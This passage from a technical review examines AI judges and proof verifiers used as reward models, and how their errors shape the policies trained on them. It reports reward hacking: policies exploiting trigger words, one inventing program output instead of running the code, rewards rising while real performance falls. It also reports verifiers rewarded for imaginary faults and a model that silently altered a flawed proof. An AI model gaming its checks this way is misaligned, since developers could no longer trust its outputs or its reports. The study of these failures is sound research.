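The policy started at 55.3 on these six benchmarks, which include competition mathematics, expert science questions and programming, at which it was already good. The combined reward still beats the outcome reward at both sizes, but the untrained 8B judge beats both. The results therefore support the claim that rewarding reasons avoids some of the harm that outcome training does to a judge, more than the claim that it makes a better judge for every purpose.

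Lai and colleagues also asked which measure of a judge best predicts its policy's performance. Across seven judges (the six in the table and RRM-32B), the policy's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with fidelity on HelpSteer3 but only 0.37 with accuracy. They conclude that accuracy alone is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness.

However, the contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but a very low fidelity score and a failed policy. The last two columns of the next table, calculated from the published scores, exclude RRM-32B.

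| Benchmark | Fidelity, seven judges | Accuracy, seven judges | Fidelity, six judges | Accuracy, six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| PPE Preference | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Fidelity is still the better predictor on all three benchmarks, but accuracy is no longer a weak one. RRM-32B should be kept in the data because the fidelity score is meant to detect judges with normal accuracy and bad reasons, and it detected this one. But one such judge is not enough to show how often this happens, and the other six judges come from only two original models.

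### How good the reference reasons are

Both measures are only as reliable as the rationales they treat as correct. In the StepFun study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of these rationales. RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference contain only labels, so Gemini received the label and explained why the preferred answer was better. For HelpSteer3, it merged several annotators' comments into one rationale. Gemini also graded the judges' rationales in the tests and was one of the judges tested.

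Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of any model on all three benchmarks. On PPE Preference it was right in 62.7% of cases, fewer than the untrained Qwen3-14B (65.2%), but only 1.6% of its right verdicts counted as spurious. Its agreement with its own way of explaining things may partly explain this result, but can't fully explain it, because models from other companies also did well. For GPT-5 with extended reasoning, 6.9% of right verdicts were spurious.

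For 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, people decided whether the rationale agreed with the reference. Gemini's decisions matched theirs closely (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). This supports using Gemini as a grader, but the people didn't check whether the reference itself was right.

A model that is given the answer may also produce a rationalisation instead of a reason. The prompt required Gemini's analysis to favour the labelled answer and, if there was no important difference, to explain how minor ones justified the label. *JPO* (2026), a study of models that predict criminal judgments, found this problem in early experiments, where a teacher model that saw the correct outcome wrote explanations that worked backwards from it. After the developers required the teacher to reason forwards from the facts, the model that learned from it responded more reliably to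 changes in a decisive fact.

Good judges may also choose the same answer for different good reasons. In the advertising example, the user wrote only "count limit 100". The annotators took this to mean characters. A judge that read it as words would have found A's advertisements short enough, but could still have preferred B for naming the product. Lai and colleagues accept that strict matching could penalise valid reasons. They reply that strong models rarely disagree with the references, so each preference usually has one main reason.

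That reply works better for clear-cut errors than for matters of taste, and the measured rate of spurious correctness also depends on the method. Another Alibaba team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), compared judges' reasons with the annotators' on HelpSteer3 in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They classed the reasons as flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, while Lai and colleagues put the same model's spurious correctness at 12.4%. A figure for spurious correctness therefore means little on its own. Comparing judges within one study is safer because they share the same references and grader.

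*Natural Language Human Feedback* found that models were less accurate at checking the reasons behind a judgment when they had no human reference. It labelled 49 judgments by hand and asked models whether the reasons were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time without a reference and 92% when it compared the reasons' main points with an annotator's. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%.

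### Whether better accuracy comes from better grounding

In both February studies, the judges with the combined reward became more accurate. They may have checked the answers more carefully, but the added reward also gave them more information to learn from. A preference label records only which answer won, while the human points in HelpSteer3, about four per pair, also show what the annotators cared about. In *R-Align*, the extra information came largely from Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model than the judges in training. A judge could use either source to predict labels better without becoming more careful.

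*EnGRICH* provides a partial control because it trained judges to imitate 12,000 human critiques. Over seven benchmarks, imitation lowered a 4-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy from 62.9% to 61.4%, while outcome training on a larger set of pairs raised it to 65.9%. Imitation raised a 12-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 63.1% to 65.2%, and outcome training raised it to 67.4%. So exposure to good reasons doesn't explain much by itself. But imitation and reinforcement learning differ in many ways, and this comparison can't show what a judge learns when its reward depends on those reasons.

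A better control would add a reward based on something like how strongly the annotators preferred the winner, which carries as much information about their preferences but none about their reasons. A planted-error test would be even more direct. Neither February study ran either test.

### Replications and later work

The earliest comparison, *Natural Language Human Feedback*, came out in January 2026. It gave a judge a bonus when its verdict was right and its main points matched an annotator's. For pairs without human reasons, a second model estimated this bonus. A 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% accuracy over seven benchmarks without the bonus and 63.4% with it. (The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the judge trained with the bonus, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) In comparisons graded by AI models, a policy trained with this judge won 52% of the time and lost 39% against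 one trained on outcomes alone.

The outcome-trained judge's reasons in that study were also more generic. It used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs across the test set, compared with 4,436 for the other judge, and used words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" more often. This agrees with the rise in one-sided praise that the first Alibaba team found.

Independent replication has been less favourable. In October 2026, *EnGRICH* reran the rewards of both Alibaba teams on its own data:

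| Reward | Accuracy, 4B judge | Accuracy, 12B judge | Policy on Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 65.9% | 67.4% | 19.2 |
| Outcome × average precision | 65.9% | 66.6% | 18.9 |
| Outcome plus bonus for matching reasons | 66.3% | 67.2% | 19.7 |
| *EnGRICH*'s own method | 69.2% | 70.3% | 21.4 |

Neither of the earlier rewards clearly improved on the outcome reward. The product reward was at a disadvantage because it needs human reasons, which were available for only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. Matching the outcome-trained 4B judge with a fifth of the data is arguably a good result. The bonus did not have this limit, but it also helped little.

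*EnGRICH*'s own method did better. A helper model learns from human critiques to list the points that a good rationale should cover. It then rewards the judge for covering them and suggests revisions when every attempt is wrong. Removing only the reward for reasons lowered the 12B judge's average accuracy from 70.3% to 68.2% and raised the share of right verdicts with unreliable reasons from 17% to 26%. A reward for reasons can therefore help on new data, but the benefit depends on the reward's design.

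*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without reference reasons. Its system, DeCert, uses AI models to check whether a rationale's claims are true, whether it covers the important differences between the answers, and whether its claims support its verdict. DeCert then trains the judge to prefer better judgments to worse ones, including when all of them reach the correct verdict. A Qwen3-8B judge trained this way reached 76.2% accuracy on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% for one trained on verdicts from the same data. On JudgeBench, it judged 52.0% of pairs correctly in both orders, compared with 48.3% for the verdict-trained judge.

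They did not find the decline in the quality of reasons that the first Alibaba team reported. On a similar measure of agreement with human points, the judge scored 0.206 before training, 0.221 after training without the pairs that differed only in their reasons, and 0.262 after training with them. The 0.221 score isn't a pure test of outcome training, because the quality of the reasons may still have influenced which judgments the team used. They also trained on fixed examples instead of using reinforcement learning, which may give a judge less opportunity to discover shortcuts.

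*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) did find a decline, in a different setting. It improved a judge by repeatedly revising its rubric. When the revisions responded only to wrong labels, the judge's agreement with human reasons collapsed on one of three criteria. Together, the studies show that optimising for verdicts can make a judge's reasons worse, but not that it usually does.

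Sun and colleagues also tested the 8B judge that the StepFun team released. On HelpSteer3, it chose correctly in 70.4% of cases with the responses in their original order, but in only 56.7% was it correct in both orders. About 19% of its correct verdicts therefore changed when the order was swapped, compared with 18% for the original Qwen3-8B. Both judges sampled their text at random, which accounts for some of the reversals. Rewarding the StepFun judge for reasons that matched the references evidently didn't make its verdicts less dependent on position. The share was 12% for DeCert's version of Qwen3-8B, although its training didn't target position either.

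The same study included a test similar to a planted-error test. Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed accordingly. With DeCert, a Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. These figures describe the rationale, not the verdict, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't show whether the judge decided for the reasons it gave.

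## Experiments on verifiers of mathematical proofs

Mathematical proofs give the clearest examples of lucky correctness, because a fault that a verifier names is usually either there or not, and an expert can check. Essays leave more room for disagreement, since two good judges can prefer the same essay for different reasons. For example, the imaginary verifier that rejected a proof over a sound inequality in line 3, when the real gap was in line 9, would earn the full outcome reward even though the fault it named doesn't exist.

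### Training on verdicts alone

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a proof verifier in this way. They first showed how easy it is to judge proofs without reading them. On one test set, they used a rule that called a proof right only if it contained "---" and its problem did not contain the word "triangle". The rule was correct 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the models that wrote the most correct proofs also tended to separate sections with dashes.

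They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model using GRPO and an outcome reward. To check whether it had learned any mathematics, they also gave it solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions ended in the wrong number, so a verifier that accepted one of those had certainly made a mistake.

| Version of the verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are valid | Accepted solutions with the right number |
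|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 100% | 23% | 60% |
| Untrained, stricter prompt | 87% | 58% | 65% |
| Trained, default prompt | 95% | 54% | 63% |

Training more than doubled the share of accepted proofs that were valid. On numerical solutions, the improvement was small and within the noise, and more than a third of those the trained verifier accepted still had the wrong answer. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the verifier mainly learned to notice stylistic faults, such as missing justifications, and to set its threshold better. The second row supports this suspicion, since a stricter prompt achieved about as much without training.

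### Meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek tried to close this gap by also rewarding the verifier for naming real faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built the verifier in five steps:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
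2. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and then predict the expert's score.
3. Experts read the verifier's analyses and graded these 0, 0.5 or 1 as well.
4. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict the experts' grades.
5. They trained the verifier further, with the meta-verifier's grade as part of its reward.

In step 2, the reward for a predicted score s′ when the expert gave s was

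score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

multiplied by 0 if the output lacked the required format. Predicting 0.5 for a worthless proof therefore earns 0.5, and predicting 0 earns 1. Shao and colleagues noticed that the verifier could earn this full reward on a flawed proof "while hallucinating non-existent issues". Nothing in the formula depends on the list of faults.

Meta-verification means checking whether the faults a judge names exist and whether they justify its verdict. The reward in step 5 was

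reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

If every fault that the verifier lists is imaginary, the grade is 0, which makes the whole reward 0 even if the score is accurate. If it lists one real fault and one imaginary one, the grade is 0.5. As with the product rewards for preference judges, good reasons can't make up for a wrong verdict.

On proofs held back from training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

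However, the meta-verifier produced both averages, and the verifier had just been trained to get high grades from it. Some of the rise could come from learning what this particular grader accepts. New expert grades would settle this, but Shao and colleagues report none for this comparison. The verifier can also improve its grade by listing only the faults it is most confident about, because the grading rules don't penalise it for missing any. That would still help a user who wants to trust the faults it lists.

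### Marking the reasons in AdvancedMathBench

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested many models on the same question, with expert notes for comparison. Its verifier set has 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. For each flawed proof, experts recorded the first fatal error, any repairable slips before it, and an explanation.

Kong and colleagues scored each verifier twice, first on its verdicts and then on its verdicts and reasons together. For the second score, another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the verifier's analysis with the experts' notes. A correct rejection earned:

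- 1 if it found every relevant error and made no serious false complaint;
- 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed some slips, or added a few minor false complaints;
- 0.5 if it missed the fatal error or its reasons were otherwise poor.

A wrong verdict earned 0. The table shows results for six of the 11 models. The last column is the average mark for a correct rejection, calculated from the two columns before it.

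| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score with reasons | Mark per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 0.92 |

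Across all 11 models, the score on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points on average once the reasons counted. GPT-5.5's score fell from 73.3 to 55.1, so its correct rejections earned an average mark of 0.75. Because reasons could earn partial marks, the share of those rejections with poor reasons could be anywhere from zero to a half, and is not necessarily a quarter. It would be zero if GPT-5.5 found the fatal error every time but never mentioned the small slips, and a half if half its rejections were perfect and the rest had poor reasons.

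For Claude Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives at most about 15%. The model rejected few proofs, but usually for the right reasons, much like the imaginary fault-finder that rejects a proof only when it has found a fault. GPT-5.5 caught nearly twice as many invalid proofs, but its reasons were weaker on average. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated a harmless omission or convention as an error.

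The marking also counts a proof as invalid if its only defects are fixable slips, so a verifier loses marks for accepting it even if the argument works. The experts' notes are final, so a verifier gets no credit for finding a real error that the experts missed.

### Does rewarding reasons improve the verdicts?

Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier from a 35-billion-parameter model, comparing a reward for the verdict with a reward based on the marks above. They tested each version on 94 held-out proofs and scored only the verdicts.

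| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 63.9% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.1% |

Verdict training mostly made the verifier more likely to reject proofs, which agrees with the NVIDIA result. Rewarding the reasons improved both figures slightly. If about half of the 94 proofs are invalid, the 4.8-point gain in rejections is two or three proofs, which is weak evidence. We also can't tell whether the reasons improved, because the test didn't grade them. Better training data helped more. Adding difficult annotated proofs, and then flawed proofs that models had repaired, brought the two figures to 81.4% and 77.0%.

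*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies meta-verification to models that check images rather than proofs, and reports that separate rewards for the verdict and the reasons worked better than a combined reward.

None of these rewards tests whether the stated fault produced the verdict. Like the superstitious lawyer, a verifier can reach its verdict first, find good reasons afterwards, and still earn the full reward. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) report a related problem in programming in *Decodable but Not Faithful*. They trained a model so that its explanations carried the results of an automatic checker. The explanations matched the checker 98.6% of the time, yet their prose described unrelated algorithms.

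### Why acceptances escape the test

A verifier that rejects a proof points to a specific fault that someone can check, but one that accepts a proof gives no such detail. DeepSeek's grading rules explicitly require its meta-verifier to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score reward then penalises the verifier for missing them. In AdvancedMathBench, a verifier that correctly accepts a valid proof earns full marks whatever its analysis contains.

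| What the verifier does | Reward for verdict only | DeepSeekMath-V2 | AdvancedMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a flawed proof for an imaginary fault | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rejects it for the fatal error, misses a small slip | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Accepts a flawed proof | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts a valid proof after checking every step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepts a valid proof without reading it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

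The DeepSeekMath-V2 column assumes that the experts scored the flawed proof 0 and that a rejection means a predicted score of 0. The last two rows are the same in every column. Meta-verification can remove the reward for lucky rejections, but a lucky acceptance gets the same reward as a careful one. This matters because wrongly accepting proofs was the main weakness of most models in the test. About 88% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained gaps in the reasoning or an incomplete argument, which a reader has to notice even though nothing on the page looks wrong.

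The direct way to test acceptances is to reread the accepted proofs. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 398 research theorems in computer science, counted a proof as correct if at least two of three AI verifiers passed it. One of the researchers reread ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. That is encouraging, but so small a sample is still compatible with an error rate of about 25% among accepted proofs.

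Planting errors is an easier way to test acceptances. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in model solutions to six olympiad problems, producing 48 test solutions that 20 models graded from 0 to 7. Two human experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with them. The study compared grades, though, whereas a sensitivity test would compare verdicts on each original and its altered copy.

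### Labelling every step

Verifiers can also judge each step of a proof. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) obtained labels for the steps from the proof checker Lean. A model wrote each step twice, in ordinary language and in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version worked. Lean then found the first step that failed. A second model discarded failures caused only by the formal language, leaving 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps.

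For a flawed proof, the verifier's reward was

reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps it labels correct) × (share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right

Every step from the first error onwards counts as incorrect. If steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are incorrect and the verifier flags only step 6, it gets a reward of 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. If it labels every step as incorrect, it gets 0.3. The reward therefore depends on where the error is, but not on why the step is wrong. For a valid proof, the verifier gets the full reward if it labels every step as correct, even if it didn't check them carefully.

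A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained this way labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 test proofs, up from 48.2%. The main comparison varied the training data rather than the reward, so it can't show how well a reward for the verdict alone would have worked.

Newer models took the same test with instructions but no special training. Claude Opus 5 labelled 80.3% of the proofs perfectly, Claude Fable 5.1 78.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 75.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 71.7%. On olympiad proofs graded by people, where only the verdict counted, their average accuracy on valid and invalid proofs ranged from 80.7% to 85.4%.

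All four models got the same 26 proofs wrong. They may share a blind spot, but some of the labels are probably wrong too. Claude Opus 5 reread a sample of flagged steps without seeing the labels. In each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps sound. Most of these were correct steps whose Lean version had failed for formal reasons.

### Rejecting after a single objection

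Verifiers miss flaws more often than they invent them, at least when the verifier is strong, so many developers check a proof repeatedly and reject it if any check finds a fault. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, studied this rule. If one check finds the flaw in an invalid proof with probability c and wrongly rejects a valid proof with probability f, then n independent checks give

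invalid proofs rejected = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

valid proofs accepted = (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose c is 30% and f is 2%:

| Checks | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 98% |
| 8 | 94% | 85% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 27% |

A majority vote would do worse here than a single check, because the chance that at least five of nine checks find the flaw is only about 10%. Huang and colleagues found that voting made almost no difference in practice.

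Their best method checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a fault. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 graded olympiad proofs, it raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from about 66% to 82% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 92% to 85%. Kong and colleagues saw smaller changes with eight checks. The share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, and the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 81.4% to 79.4%.

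Some proofs that a verifier seems to reject wrongly may in fact contain errors. Huang and colleagues reread proofs that graders had marked as correct but a verifier had rejected. Of GPT-5's 20 rejections, nine identified a critical error that the graders had missed, nine identified a minor one, and two were nonsense. For the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. A verifier that reports nonexistent errors in valid proofs presumably does the same in flawed proofs, where its rejection is counted as correct.

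The formula is also too favourable, because checks by the same model are not independent. A flaw that the verifier never recognises will pass all 64 checks. DeepSeek's search for competition proofs stopped when a proof passed 64 checks or after 16 rounds of revision. Experts confirmed complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and those proofs had passed every check. These results don't show that every proof that passes 64 checks is valid.

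When verifiers must be unanimous, a technical failure in one of them can also affect the result. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which two verifiers rejected a proof on its merits and the third crashed. The system recorded the crash as a rejection, so the result looked like three independent objections.

### Who checks the meta-verifier

DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier by reinforcement learning to match the experts' grades, but did not reward it for its reasons. The meta-verifier could therefore give an analysis the right grade for the wrong reason, just as the first verifier could with a proof.

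Shao and colleagues argue that the second task is easier, because confirming a fault that someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it. That seems right for rejections, and it means each level can be more reliable than the one below, but it doesn't help with faults that nobody has pointed out.

DeepSeek used the verifier and meta-verifier to label later training data. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a fault. A proof got a low score if the vote upheld enough analyses with that score, and a score of 1, meaning correct, if it upheld no reported fault. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human annotators. Shao and colleagues say that checks showed good agreement with experts, but give no figures. The weakness is that if the verifier misses some kind of error, proofs with that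 error will be labelled correct, and the next verifier will lose reward for reporting it.

The meta-verifier in AdvancedMathBench has an easier task, since it only compares an analysis with the experts' notes. It agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time, even though the same model, used as a verifier without notes, rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs. Its reliability depends on the experts' notes, so it can't be used on proofs that no expert has read.

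### What machine-checked proofs settle

Lean avoids this regress because a small program checks every formal step without judgment. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem is true, but two questions remain.

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that Lean checks the proof but not whether the formal theorem is the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example that a continuous function f on a compact set reaches a maximum. A careless formal translation might state only that for every point y there is a point x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19% of automatic translations changed the meaning.

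The other question is whether the written proof is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without pointing out the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the formal proof was valid, but the written proof was still wrong.

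Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and uses a different series. The researchers argue that the Lean proof establishes the theorem but doesn't verify every lemma in the paper, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

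Checking the written argument step by step still requires a judge. *FaithSieve* (2026) translates each step into Lean and then asks a language model whether the translation is faithful. In user studies, *LeanSide* (2026), which also uses Lean to check written proofs, rarely passed a faulty or incomplete proof, but it wrongly reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs and called four more incomplete. A developer who needs only a true theorem can rely on Lean once someone has confirmed that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem, but rewarding a model for a sound written proof still requires a verifier.

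## What happens when such a judge trains another model

Expert notes, meta-verifiers and formal translations all cost more than labels, so a developer might object that lucky correctness doesn't matter as long as the judge is right often enough. If 95% of its verdicts match the labels, the other 5% look like noise, and reinforcement learning averages over many thousands of verdicts.

This objection is weakest when the verdict is used as another model's reward. Training makes the policy produce more of whatever the judge accepts, so the judge soon grades answers that differ from those the developer used to measure its accuracy. In StepFun's experiments, one judge had ordinary accuracy, but the policy trained with it collapsed while its reward rose. Whether this happens depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

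### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct. It is systematic if its probability depends on other features of the question or answer, such as a keyword, the layout or the type of problem.

The judge's random errors occur at the same rate throughout training, because the policy can't affect them. Systematic errors can become more or less common if the policy learns to produce or avoid the features that trigger them.

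### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Let f be the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and g the false negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0. On average, a right answer then earns 1 − g and a wrong one f. If a share s of the policy's answers to a question is right, the average reward is

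m = s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f

The training algorithm subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves

right answers: (1 − g) − m = (1 − s)(1 − f − g)

wrong answers: f − m = −s(1 − f − g)

With a perfect judge, f and g are zero and the results are 1 − s and −s. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by

J = 1 − f − g

Statisticians call J Youden's index. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so J is 0.7. If 40% of the policy's answers are right, the signal for a right answer falls from +0.60 to +0.42, and the signal for a wrong one shrinks from −0.40 to −0.28. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which hardly differs here between a perfect judge (0.49) and this one (0.50).

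The policy still improves when J is positive, but more slowly, and gets worse when J is negative, as Rad and colleagues found for random errors in rewards. When J is 0, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the policy learns nothing.

### Four judges with the same J

The derivation assumes that f and g stay fixed and are the same for every answer. The four imaginary verifiers with 75% accuracy show what can happen when this assumption fails. All four have a J of 0.5 on their original set of solutions, but they would train a policy very differently.

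- The coin-flipper's errors are random, provided that it also chooses at random which solutions to work through. J stays at 0.5 and the policy keeps improving.
- The layout verifier accepts whatever is long and tidy. Suppose half of the policy's answers to a question are right, and that three quarters of the right ones are long and tidy but only one quarter of the wrong ones. Right answers gain at first because more of them are tidy. But a tidy wrong answer earns as much as a tidy right one, so training has no reason to change the ratio between them, which is three to one. Once every answer is long and tidy, 75% are right, the verifier accepts them all, and J is 0.
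- The difficulty verifier teaches nothing from the start. GRPO compares answers to the same question, and this verifier gives all of them the same verdict, so every advantage is zero.
- The fault-finder's effect depends on which faults it misses. If it overlooks half of each kind at random, it only slows learning. If it catches every slip in arithmetic but never notices a missing case, the policy can earn full reward by leaving out the difficult cases.

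The layout verifier could also lower the policy's accuracy, rather than just stall its improvement, on a question where the policy's tidy answers are right less often than its other answers. The fault-finder shows that a judge with good grounds for every rejection can still be exploited, because the policy can shift towards answers with faults the judge misses.

### Planting errors in a perfect checker

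Egashira and colleagues tested such differences by adding errors to a checker that was otherwise always right. They used a variant of GRPO to train two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows how often each model answered new questions correctly after training. Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo 16.2%.

| What the checker did wrong | Qwen | OLMo |
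|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected right answers written in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted every answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted every answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

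Random errors did little harm to Qwen, even when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers. They harmed OLMo more, perhaps partly because training stopped after a fixed number of steps. Rejecting right answers because of their format did almost no harm, because the models learned to use another format. Accepting wrong answers because they had a feature that the models could easily produce did much more harm.

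The two trigger words had such different effects because the models learned a way of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", they opened their answers with the word and still did the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", they wrote a program and made up its output without running it.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They take the answers that contain the trigger and average the advantages that a perfect checker would have given them. The result is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than the policy's other answers. They then trained 51 more models, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

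| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompanied right answers spread, and learning then stalled, as it would with the layout verifier. A phrase that accompanied wrong answers ruined the model if it was common at the start. The model trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without solving anything. Rarer phrases of this kind tended to disappear before they could spread.

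Two further experiments show that a checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how well models trained with it will do. In one, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the true value, but only on one side of it. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first than the checker that allowed errors on both sides, yet the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. In the other, the checker rewarded "python" only half the time. The models no longer exploited the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

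The second result suggests that a judge that applies a shortcut erratically may be a safer source of reward than one that applies it every time. Training a judge to be more consistent could therefore make it more dangerous if the training leaves the shortcut in place.

The harm a judge's error does depends on the policy as well as the judge. Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with a version of Qwen that had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other models did not harm it. All these triggers were artificial and the task was simple, but a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

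### Evidence that an imperfect judge is good enough

The best support for the objection comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and rewarded it for the share of tests its program passed. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, inverted every test result for all the answers to that problem.

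Without errors, the model scored 0.890 on 90 other problems near the end of training. The average drop in score was under 1 percentage point with p up to 20%, and about 2 points at 30%. The model's best score fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. Plesner and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals allow larger drops and that their results don't establish a general limit.

Plesner and colleagues inverted whole groups of rewards, which is a mild kind of noise. Inverting a group reverses every advantage in it, just as a wrong label does when a judge is being trained, so the average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2p, which equals J because both error rates are p. Each group's comparisons are either all right or all reversed, and most groups are right. Errors in individual answers disrupt the comparisons within a group. The model's best score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 when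 10% of whole groups were inverted, and 0.864 when the results of 10% of individual answers were inverted.

They also replaced the tests with AI judges, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the result with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 0.704, and its score later fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one was less often right when it predicted a pass.

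Plesner and colleagues did only one run with each judge and don't claim to know why the smaller judge failed. The reward rose while the score fell, as one would expect if the policy had found something the judge wrongly accepted. Plesner and colleagues say that their artificial noise doesn't represent a judge's persistent blind spots, which are the main worry about shortcuts. The experiments therefore support the objection only for judges whose errors are random.

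### Systematic errors that did little harm

Some persistent errors do not mislead a policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors that nobody had planted. Many Python problems originally came with so few tests that some wrong programs pass, and these programs pass every time.

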